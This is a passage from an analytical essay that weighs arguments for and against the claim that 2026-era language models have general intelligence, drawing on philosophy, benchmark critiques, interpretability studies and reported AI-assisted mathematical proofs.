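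The words "a human" are also ambiguous. If they cover everything that some human can do, no individual qualifies, since nobody is a surgeon, a patent lawyer and a concert pianist. If they mean what a typical adult can do, lacking one ordinary ability matters more. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says current models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains but lack, among other things, lasting learning from experience. The first premise of Chen and colleagues mentions mathematics, language and science but not learning over months, so a model with fixed parameters can satisfy it. Anyone who thinks such learning is essential should reject the first premise, however well models do on the third.

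*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the article shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people associate with superintelligence or film robots. It describes human-level intelligence as a set of intertwined abilities, so the answer to the question in the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. This criticism of the label is fair, but it doesn't refute the claim about breadth and depth.

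A reply in *Nature* accuses Chen and colleagues of weakening the meaning of AGI. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite Legg and Hutter and say that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Early definitions varied more than this suggests. Gubrud's 1997 definition mentioned replacing people in industrial and military operations, and Legg and Hutter's measure gives a score but sets no threshold for general intelligence. Robustness may well be a better requirement than the one Chen and colleagues use, but the case for it needs an argument other than that it came first.

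### The look-up table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass the Turing test by finding the conversation so far in its table and printing the stored reply. On Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin uses this example against Chen and colleagues. The table would behave exactly like an intelligent speaker, yet nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence cannot consist of behaviour.

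No one could build the table. If each word of a 100-word conversation has only ten sensible successors, there are 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers this irrelevant because his point is about the concept of intelligence. He is right that the example defeats a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour. But the second premise requires only that behaviour be evidence of intelligence, and the table's impossibility matters to that claim. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A file of that size can't contain a reply to every conversation, so the model has to compute its replies, whether or not it does so intelligently. Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models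 are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Maudlin's better argument concerns background knowledge. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not in a shop known to stock realistic imitations. Likewise, we know that other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, whereas engineers trained language models to reproduce human text.

Suppose, for illustration, that a speaker with general intelligence has a 90% chance of holding a good conversation, and a person without it has a 1% chance. A good conversation is then 90 times as likely if the person has general intelligence, so it raises an initial 50% probability that they have it to 99%. But a system trained on trillions of words of human writing might have a 60% chance of holding the same conversation without general intelligence. For that system, a good conversation is only 1.5 times as likely with general intelligence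 as without it, so it raises the probability from 50% to 60%.

The same behaviour can therefore be strong evidence about a person but weak evidence about a machine, even when the judge is unbiased. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept a version of this point, noting that a person who passes a law exam can usually do related work too, while developers may have tuned a model to the exam's types of question. The second premise must change accordingly. Behaviour still counts as evidence for machines, but the most useful behaviour is what a system could not easily produce by imitating its training data.

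### Whether the known mechanism is explanation enough

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) disputes the fourth premise. Chen and colleagues treat people and models as black boxes and compare their outputs, but Vannacci argues that only the human mind is a black box. Engineers designed language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. In his view, that principle is enough to explain what the models do without invoking intelligence, and establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

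This test is too strict. A computer's operations fully account for the behaviour of any program, however intelligent, so no program could pass, although Vannacci says he does not rule out AGI in principle. Similarly, if neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of neurons, people would still be intelligent, because a complete explanation of the parts does not rule out a useful description of the whole.

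A tiny model that cannot add and a large one that solves olympiad problems both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain the difference between them. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, says in Johnson's account that researchers lack a detailed explanation of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci's letter does establish that using "general intelligence" as an explanation needs justification. It is justified if it helps people predict how a model will do on new kinds of tasks.

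Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the related objection that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to sort photographs by whether people appeared in them, and sorted new ones correctly too, but no one infers from this that pigeons can reason flexibly. In a more recent study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

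In the second example, the researchers found a difference in behaviour by asking about confidence as well as the final rating. The example is therefore a stronger argument for better tests than for looking inside the model. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish critics who say that an AGI must be built in a certain way, whatever it can do, from critics who predict that a system built in the wrong way will fail at something. Only the prediction can be tested, and a system that passes a well-designed test refutes it.

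### Benchmarks and robustness

Quattrociocchi and colleagues dispute the third premise, arguing that success on benchmarks is not the same as competence in new situations. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on similar material. The researchers cite medical studies in which models answered correctly even when key information was missing, which suggests that the models had not needed it. In these studies, minor changes to the questions also made the models' answers unstable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length review, likewise reports that small changes can cause models to make errors, and that their text is sometimes inconsistent with their actions as agents.

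*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) goes further, arguing that higher scores are no evidence that a model meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because the available benchmarks do not cover all of them. This is too strong if it means that scores are irrelevant. A test of half the requirements can still reveal a failure, so passing it must be some evidence of success, though it shows nothing about the other half.

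Chen and colleagues respond to complaints about models' errors, such as invented facts, by pointing out that people have false memories and cognitive biases, often with great confidence. Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that the two kinds of error are quite different. Another contributor adds that a model's errors are much harder to predict than those of a philosophy professor, who can say roughly which subjects she is weak in. This difference matters in practice because an employer can work around a weakness that an employee admits to.

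Unpredictable errors less clearly count against general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that tasks that are easy for people may be hard for an AI, so even a very capable system will sometimes fail at something that looks obvious. Such a failure does not disprove outstanding general intelligence. For the same reason, an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not establish broad ability. The third premise is therefore harder to refute but also harder to defend, because its supporters have to show competence domain by domain.

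### Systems that only answer

Chen and colleagues agree that language models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that intelligence does not require autonomy. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they say would be intelligent if it answered questions accurately, even if it spoke only when asked.

Conner considers this argument much too hasty. He finds it at least plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them adaptively. If so, he argues, language models are not generally intelligent and never could be. The oracle example does not refute this, because people who would call the oracle *intelligent* might not call it *generally* intelligent.

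"Forming goals" can mean setting intermediate goals within an assigned task or choosing the task itself. Models of 2026 regularly set intermediate goals. An agent asked to prepare a tax return may decide to find a missing form, open a browser and correct an earlier mistake, even though the user mentioned none of these steps. Models do not normally decide, without any request, that tax returns are worth preparing. Most employees also work on tasks that someone else has chosen, and nobody doubts their general intelligence for that reason. Being unable to choose any aims of one's own would be a greater limitation, but it seems to be one of motivation rather than problem solving.

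The definition used also matters. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems", so an oracle could not be an AGI under it, while DeepMind rates autonomy on a separate scale. *Six misconceptions* objects to the opposite mistake, inferring from a model's broad competence that it must have agency or experiences. Chen and colleagues' argument does not depend on that inference, and they reject it for autonomy.

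### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

The claim reached a much wider public on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Greg Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Brockman predicted that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model. His prediction is about how people will use the term, which is hard to check now.

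In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and concludes that it has become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently used nearly the same words, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Brockman did cite evidence, including Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and its ability to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed.

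Jensen Huang's announcement a few days later was his second of the year, as TechSpot notes in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In the first, he had cited the popularity of AI agents, which is evidence of demand more than of intelligence. Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI was about to sell access to Astra. It had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

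Having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false, and Chen and colleagues also appeal to their opponents' motives. The abstract of Eddy Keming Chen's UC San Diego Extended Studies talk, *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, describes the causes of experts' reluctance to accept AGI as "part conceptual, part emotional, and part commercial". Only the conceptual part bears on whether the experts are right. The problem with Brockman's and Huang's statements is that they give no definition, and so no premises to examine.

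Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but one such failure would refute only the claim that Astra matches *all* human abilities, which Chen and colleagues do not make. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked which humans a system has to be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by, but the lack of a stable definition is a reason to withhold judgement rather than to answer no.

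Gary Marcus responded to Astra that no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. This only partly affects the argument, because three of the tasks require prize-winning work, which belongs in the superhuman tier that Chen and colleagues do not require. The other seven are more relevant, especially following a new film and learning almost any new video game, since ordinary people can do both.

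### What the results of late 2026 change

The third premise is much stronger than it was in February. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that language models struggle with long tasks, but METR now finds that the best ones can finish software tasks that take a person about a week. The models have also become better at using software made for people. According to OpenAI, Astra can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city scene and animate a car's transmission, each in a standard design program. Fried cautioned that it remained to be seen how reliably Astra could do such work in the real world. Astra matched freelancers on only about a fifth of their projects, which is a serious shortfall for an employer but matters less to the third premise, since few people could match freelancers on that many projects.

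The fourth premise has also gained some support. Astra completed unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games whose rules it had to discover, and a system that can only imitate its training data would be unlikely to do that. With the invented numbers above, such a result lowers the 0.6. However, no score could satisfy Vannacci, because a known mechanism would have produced it too.

The first two premises have hardly changed. The principle that machines deserve the same standard as people is a claim about fairness and evidence, so a better model does not make it more or less true. Benchmarks also cannot determine whether general intelligence includes lasting learning or choosing one's own aims. Someone who considers either essential can accept every result of 2026 and still deny that Astra has general intelligence.

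## The case that deep learning cannot produce general intelligence

Some critics would deny that Astra has general intelligence whatever its test results, because of how engineers built it. Their argument, often shortened to the remark that a chatbot is "just deep learning", has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Current models are deep networks fitted to human data.
2. A system built this way can do only what its data cover.
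3. General intelligence requires going beyond that.
4. So current models are a variant of deep learning and not general intelligence.

Premise 1 alone does not lead to the conclusion, because deep learning is a method and general intelligence is an ability. Premise 3 is fairly uncontroversial, since Chollet, Legg and Hutter all expect a general system to cope with unfamiliar situations. Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 2 and what it means for data to "cover" a task.

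### Closed scope

Goertzel gives the most careful version of premise 2. He describes narrow AI as tied to a specific set of tasks, unable to carry what it has learned into very different contexts or to interpret a task flexibly in light of the wider world. Because "narrow" poorly describes a model that can discuss both tax law and Portuguese cooking, he uses "closed-scope" instead. In his view, a language model's scope is part of the set of tasks that people have demonstrated on the internet. This scope is wider than any one person's, so a user can chat with a model for months without reaching its limits and may conclude that it has none.

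Humanity as a whole has no such limit. Goertzel points out that a century ago nobody knew how to do many of the things that people now demonstrate online. One way to test his view would be to train a model only on text from before 1905 and see whether it arrived at relativity. If the model could not go beyond its training data, it would write competent physics of that period but nothing later.

Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis", which he stated under that name in 2014, is that creating systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating narrower ones. If this is right, adding data to a closed-scope system would widen its scope but not make it general. Goertzel reports no consensus on the hypothesis. Most researchers around the AGI conferences have worked under some version of it, while many who came to the subject through deep learning expect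 step-by-step improvement to be enough.

Goertzel, though, mainly compares a model with humanity rather than with one person. Most people have general intelligence but never discover anything new to science. If premise 3 requires new science, it excludes nearly everyone, but if it requires only what ordinary people can do, such as settling into an unfamiliar job, a model could satisfy it without inventing relativity. A model that did make discoveries would still count against premise 2 on either reading of premise 3.

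### Rules and examples

Taken literally, premise 2 is false even for the one-parameter model "output = w × input". Trained on one example, an input of 2 with a correct output of 6, the model gives about 3,000 for an input of 1,000, which is far outside its data. That answer is right if the true rule is "multiply by 3" and badly wrong if the true rule is "add 4", which fits the example equally well. Any fitted model produces some output for cases outside its data, but its accuracy there depends on whether training has found the rule behind the examples or a different rule that agrees with it on those examples.

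Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for such a rule in a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. The training data were lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", from 20 million games of random legal play. The data did not show the board or indicate that the game had two colours of disc or that discs could change colour. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. Memorising the games does not explain this accuracy, because a second network, trained without the quarter of games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02% on games with that opening.

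The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the state of each square from the transformer's internal numbers. The probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe trained on a transformer with random parameters. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so they also changed the internal numbers until the probe's output changed to a different disc on one square. The transformer's predictions mostly shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for boards that no real game could produce. This is good evidence that the transformer computed the positions of the discs and used them to choose moves, although its training data contained only the names of squares.

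In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict positions almost perfectly. If it had done so by learning Newton's law, it should have needed little extra training to predict the force on each planet. After that extra training, it still predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described these predictions, they found a complicated expression unlike Newton's, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The network seemed to have learned many local shortcuts instead of one law.

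They also tested transformers trained on Othello. After a little extra training to reproduce the whole board, a network often produced a wrong board with the same legal next moves as the real one. The two studies are compatible, because a network can contain information about the discs even if how it handles a new task depends mainly on what helped it predict the next move.

A model that relies on shortcuts can work well until conditions change. In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. One gave valid directions almost every time, but when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%, whereas a driver with a correct map would have gone around the closures.

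Premise 2 is a claim about every system built this way, so the Othello network is enough to refute it as stated. Vafa's results support a weaker claim, that a network can predict accurately without having learned the underlying rule. People can do this too, as Johannes Kepler did in 1609 when he used ellipses to predict the positions of planets, almost eighty years before Isaac Newton published the law of gravity that explains those ellipses. All these networks were also small, and each learned from a single kind of data, so results from them cannot settle what a model trained on most of the web has learned.

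### Results that no training text contained

In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", and many people now use the phrase for the view that models only rearrange their training text. Unsolved problems are a good test of this view because no training text contains the answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the phrase ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written on the day the most famous of these problems was solved.

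If an engineer has to connect several towns by cable, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. A simple way to find it is to sort the possible links by cost and accept each one in turn unless it would close a loop. Sorting makes this slower than linear, so doubling the number of links more than doubles the work. Researchers already had a linear-time method that relied on random choices, and a method without random choices that came extremely close to linear time. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a linear-time method without random choices in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*.

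The gain in speed hardly matters in practice, but the problem had been open for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recalls that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it. He also quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

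Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average distribution. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accept it. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists checks of all 175,187 files.

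Blind search could not have found this proof. Even with only two plausible options at each of the first 1,000 lines, there would be about 10³⁰¹ routes to try. Finding it required a good way to judge which steps were promising, and that judgment had to work on mathematics that nobody had written down.

Alpöge supplied some of it by choosing the approach, which extends an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used for a simpler, related problem. He credits Claude with outpacing him near the end. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence about what a model can do alone than the spanning-tree algorithm, where the people involved described their intellectual contribution to the discovery as minimal.

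A sceptic can still say, with some justification, that the models combined ideas they had read about. Anthropic described an earlier result of Claude's on the same function as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that the permanent, a relative of the determinant of a matrix, is much harder to compute than the determinant. According to Aaronson, both proofs end with diagonalisation, which he calls the oldest trick in the book. But neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme that specialists had built largely for this problem, so the models did not simply follow the approach recommended in the literature.

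Human mathematicians combine known ideas too. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by joining and extending tools that others had developed. Bill Gasarch (2026) jokes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well. If combining known ideas in a new way counts as staying within the data, premise 2 may be true, but premise 3 is false, because most of what we admire in human thinkers would also stay within their data. If it counts as going beyond the data, premise 3 may be true, but premise 2 is false. It is hard to find a single meaning of "cover" that makes both premises true, as the argument requires.

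### The reply from checkable fields

A better reply is that mathematics is a special case, because a program can check a proof. On this view, the results of 2026 come from reinforcement learning and tools such as Lean, and are a poor guide to how well models will do in law, management or fiction.

The proofs offer some support for this. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that this proof came with a Lean certificate, and quotes Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and compared the text to the writing of someone on psychedelics. The proof was therefore excellent in correctness, which a program can check, but poor in writing quality, which a program can't check. This weakness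 may not be fundamental, however, because Gasarch's co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the proof and got one.

The range of checkable tasks is also large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would include much of programming and engineering, and some AI research.

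Whatever the reply's merits, accepting it means giving up premise 1 as it stands. That premise describes the models as networks fitted to human data, and premise 2 derives their limits from those data. If a model learned to prove theorems largely by trying things out and receiving rewards, it was also fitted to the results of its own attempts, so we can no longer infer its limits from those of human data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had already learned this way in one narrow field. In 2017 it learned Go without any human games and, after three days, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero used deep learning, so a deep learning system need not be fitted to human data.

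Giving the credit to tools raises a different difficulty, because Lean is a proof checker, not a neural network. If the model and Lean solved the problem together, the system that solved it is not just a variant of deep learning, so the conclusion about deep learning no longer applies to it.

A defender can repair the argument by changing both premises. Premise 1 would become "current models are deep networks fitted to human data and to automatic rewards", and premise 2 would become "such a system can go beyond human data only where something can check its answers quickly". This version is consistent with the models' mathematical results in 2026 and with METR's finding that models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But it is an empirical claim about how far skill carries over from checkable tasks to others, and the fact that the models use deep learning does not establish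 it. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclose too little about training for outsiders to tell how much of the mathematical ability came from rewards and how much from pretraining.

### Landgrebe and Smith: minds that mathematics cannot model

Some critics think no experiment is needed because general intelligence in a machine is impossible in principle. The data scientist Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith made this argument in a 2022 book. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restated it in October. It has three main premises:

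1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living organism in a natural and social environment.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. A computer can do only what some mathematical model describes.

They conclude that no computer will reproduce intelligent behaviour as a whole. They call a system complex, rather than just complicated, if it exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and keeps changing the range of states it can be in.

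The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's money each round by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the mean wealth of a very large group that starts with $100 each grows to about $265 after 20 rounds. But a typical player wins ten rounds and loses ten, and ends with 100 × (1.5 × 0.6)¹⁰, or about $35. A few lucky players raise the mean, so the group average is a poor guide to how one player is likely to do.

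The standard guarantees that a machine learning model will perform well on new cases assume that those cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic and never meets this condition, so good performance in training does not guarantee good performance later.

Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical objections. The first is that, according to theorems from 1989, a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They reply that the theorems do not guarantee that training will find the right parameters, and that they assume a fixed function, whereas people and their surroundings keep changing. The second objection is that the brain is a physical system, and a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate any physical system. They reply that the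 simulation would need the exact state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure, and that a perfect copy of one brain would still not predict an open environment.

Both replies seem right, and neither objection shows that anyone can build a general intelligence. But the claim that building one is impossible needs more support, because it assumes that a machine has to model the human mind to match its abilities. William Rapaport disputes this assumption in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a response to the book. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, that they do not rule out other kinds of theory, and that a perfect model may be unnecessary. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without following every atom as the protein folds.

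Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist and count language models among them, since these produce mostly correct syntax. But they don't show how good a partial model can become. The lack of a guarantee that a model will carry over to new conditions doesn't settle this either. A doctor who moves from London to Lagos has no guarantee that her experience will carry over, and much of it does. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they say that brains can do this. So at least one kind of finite physical system does it without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, and they need to explain why no computer could do the same.

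Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of benchmarks is better supported. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored only about 23% on a replacement test with private code, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the original, though the new tasks were also harder. Landgrebe and Smith write that bad benchmarks weaken the evidence for general intelligence but do not show that it is impossible.

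Leaked answers cannot explain the solution of an open problem, however, because there was no answer to leak. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this was already false, since most sentences users type are new and models handle them routinely. It is more plausible as a prediction about unfamiliar kinds of problem, but six weeks after Landgrebe and Smith wrote it, Claude and Alpöge produced millions of lines of new and correct mathematics. Defenders can say that mathematics is exactly the kind of orderly system that Landgrebe and Smith exclude from their claim. That would save the prediction, but their argument would then not rule out machines surpassing people across the whole of mathematics.

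Their argument also isn't specific to deep learning. If it succeeds, it rules out general intelligence in every computer program, including those that contain no neural network. Someone who accepts it has a reason to deny that current models are generally intelligent, but only because they are programs, not because they use deep learning.

### Van Rooij and colleagues: learning as an intractable problem

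Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) direct their argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* at learning from data. They imagine an engineer who can use any possible learning method and has as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she wants, each paired with the situation in which it occurred. Her task is to find a program of limited size that behaves as a human might. The program only has to do noticeably better than choosing at random, which would succeed 1% of the time if 1% of the possible behaviours in a situation would pass as human.

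Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this task is intractable. A method is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a tractable method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while an intractable one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. They show that a tractable method for the engineer's task would also give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, a large class that includes many scheduling and routing puzzles. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method for NP exists. The researchers conclude that building human-like AI by learning from data is practically impossible, and that systems that seem to achieve it are decoys.

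The assumption about NP still looks safe. Aaronson puts the probability that P differs from NP, a closely related conjecture, at 96%. He had lowered his estimate slightly after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that one standard NP problem takes exponential time. Intractable problems may therefore not always require exponential time, but the theorem is unaffected.

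In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) identifies a more serious problem. The proof needs the examples to come from an arbitrary distribution, which an opponent could make as difficult as possible. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, and it may have a lot of structure that makes it easier to learn. Guerzhoy adds that any repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the kinds of pattern that a given learning method tends to find.

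Worst-case results are often a bad guide to practice. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved around 1990 that training a network with just three units is NP-complete in the worst case, yet engineers now routinely train networks with billions of parameters. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues also doesn't seem to depend on facts about people, so if it ruled out learning human behaviour, similar reasoning would appear to rule out learning to label photographs, which AlexNet did in 2012.

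A defender of the theorem can reply that nobody has identified the structure that would make human behaviour easy to learn, and that the burden is on those who say it exists. It is fair to ask for a theory of that structure, but the models' success is some evidence that it exists. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of short conversations, far more than random text would achieve. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty of learning grows as situations become longer and more complicated. A model could succeed at five-minute chats and still fail at harder things. But the result suggests that if learning becomes hopeless at some point, that point is further away than the word "decoys" implies.

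The theorem also has the same problem with premise 1 as the argument from human data, because it concerns learning to imitate people from examples. A model that discovers a proof by trial and error is not imitating anyone, and a machine could be generally intelligent while behaving very differently from a human.

### Intelligence as a standing among people

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Fenoglio argues that calling a language model generally intelligent is a category mistake, however capable the model becomes. On this view, statements count as right, justified or responsible only within a practice in which people challenge one another and answer for what they say. A model produces sentences, but people judge whether those sentences are correct and bear the consequences of relying on them.

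Fenoglio is right about accountability. If a structural engineer uses a model's faulty calculation, investigators will question the engineer. But forecasters and employers mostly use "general intelligence" to mean an ability, and a gifted child can have an ability without being answerable for its use. Fenoglio says that no behaviour could meet his criterion, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give machines the standing they lack. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a deep network to fail at any particular task, and it would apply equally to a machine built in some other way.

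### What a defender can still hold

A narrower form of the closed-scope argument is still defensible. Every famous result of 2026 answers a question that people had already asked, in the Riemann case 167 years earlier. Goertzel was impressed that humanity keeps creating new kinds of task. Relativity answered some old questions, but it also gave physicists black holes and gravitational waves to study. A defender of the argument can reasonably say that no model has yet opened up a field in this way, and that solving hard problems on request is a different ability. As partial counterevidence, Anthropic reports that Claude's earlier result on the zeta function was an unintended by-product of a request to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper.

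A defender can also separate proving from understanding. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) compares Alpöge's achievement to finding a book in a library that contains all possible books, though he admits that the comparison may give Alpöge too little credit. He thinks that proof and understanding have become two different things, and that work on the hypothesis can now begin. Michael Rubinstein (2026) has started that work in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with help from three companies' models. His 265-page draft guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical mathematical terms, none of which it proves outright. It is hard to say whether Claude understood the proof in any sense that people do not yet. But this defence is limited, because it concedes the ability to prove theorems and disputes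 only whether understanding lies behind it.

Goertzel's practical claim does not depend on premise 2 in its strict form. He holds that incremental improvement of language models will not reach human-level AGI with the computing power anyone can realistically obtain. A deep network could go well beyond its training data in mathematics and still be a bad route to a machine that learns a trade over several years. Whether it is a bad route depends mostly on how much computing power it needs, which abilities it lacks and how fast it improves, and only slightly on the fact that language models are a variant of deep learning.

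## Whether current models are a step toward general intelligence

Goertzel considers the incremental improvement of language models a bad route to human-level AGI, yet he finds it plausible that an AGI will contain one. He can hold both views because "a step toward AGI" has at least four meanings:

1. The model's abilities are closer to the human level than those of earlier models.
2. A later AGI will have the model, or something like it, as a component.
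3. The model helps researchers build AGI sooner.
4. The method that produced the model will produce AGI if developers continue with it.

The history of aircraft shows that a technology can be a step toward a goal in one sense but not in another. Between 1909 and 1939, propeller planes raised the air speed record from under 80 to 755 km/h, which brought pilots much closer to the speed of sound. But the tips of a propeller move faster than the plane, so they reach the speed of sound first and lose efficiency. A rocket plane finally broke the sound barrier in 1947. Propeller planes were therefore a step in measured ability, and their wings and controls became components of later aircraft, but better propellers would not have broken the barrier. A technology can also be a step only because it helps with the research. PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, has no intelligence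 but has saved AI researchers a great deal of time.

People who call language models a dead end usually mean that the method won't lead to general intelligence. They can be right even when a company accurately reports a record score, because the score measures what a current model can do.

It's also unclear how much a method can change before it counts as a different one. Goertzel excludes from his category of language models future systems that replace backpropagation, or that train the network jointly with a large knowledge graph. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems was a smaller but still substantial change. Someone who predicted in 2022 that more text and more parameters would not be enough can cite it as evidence that they were right, and so can someone who predicted that deep learning would keep improving.

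### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, compared its claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. In a 2012 article, he credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake the "first-step fallacy". The fallacy is assuming that an early success lies on a continuous path to the goal, with no unexpected obstacle in between.

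Andrew Ng's *AGI Progress Report*, an undated letter from the early years of chatbots, gives two examples of systems that moved AI forward but that some people took for much stronger technology than they were. IBM promoted Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as a system for all sorts of applications, and DeepMind's AlphaGo inspired similar hopes. Ng described the advances in language models at the time as one exciting year in what might be a journey of 50 or 100 years.

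The first-step fallacy is a good reason not to infer from early progress that current models will lead to general intelligence. It does not show that they are on the wrong path, since the first kilometre of a walk from Paris to Rome is also a tiny part of the whole. We can calculate that a monkey at the top of a 30-metre tree has covered less than a ten-millionth of the distance to the moon because we know where the moon is, but nobody knows how far current models are from AGI.

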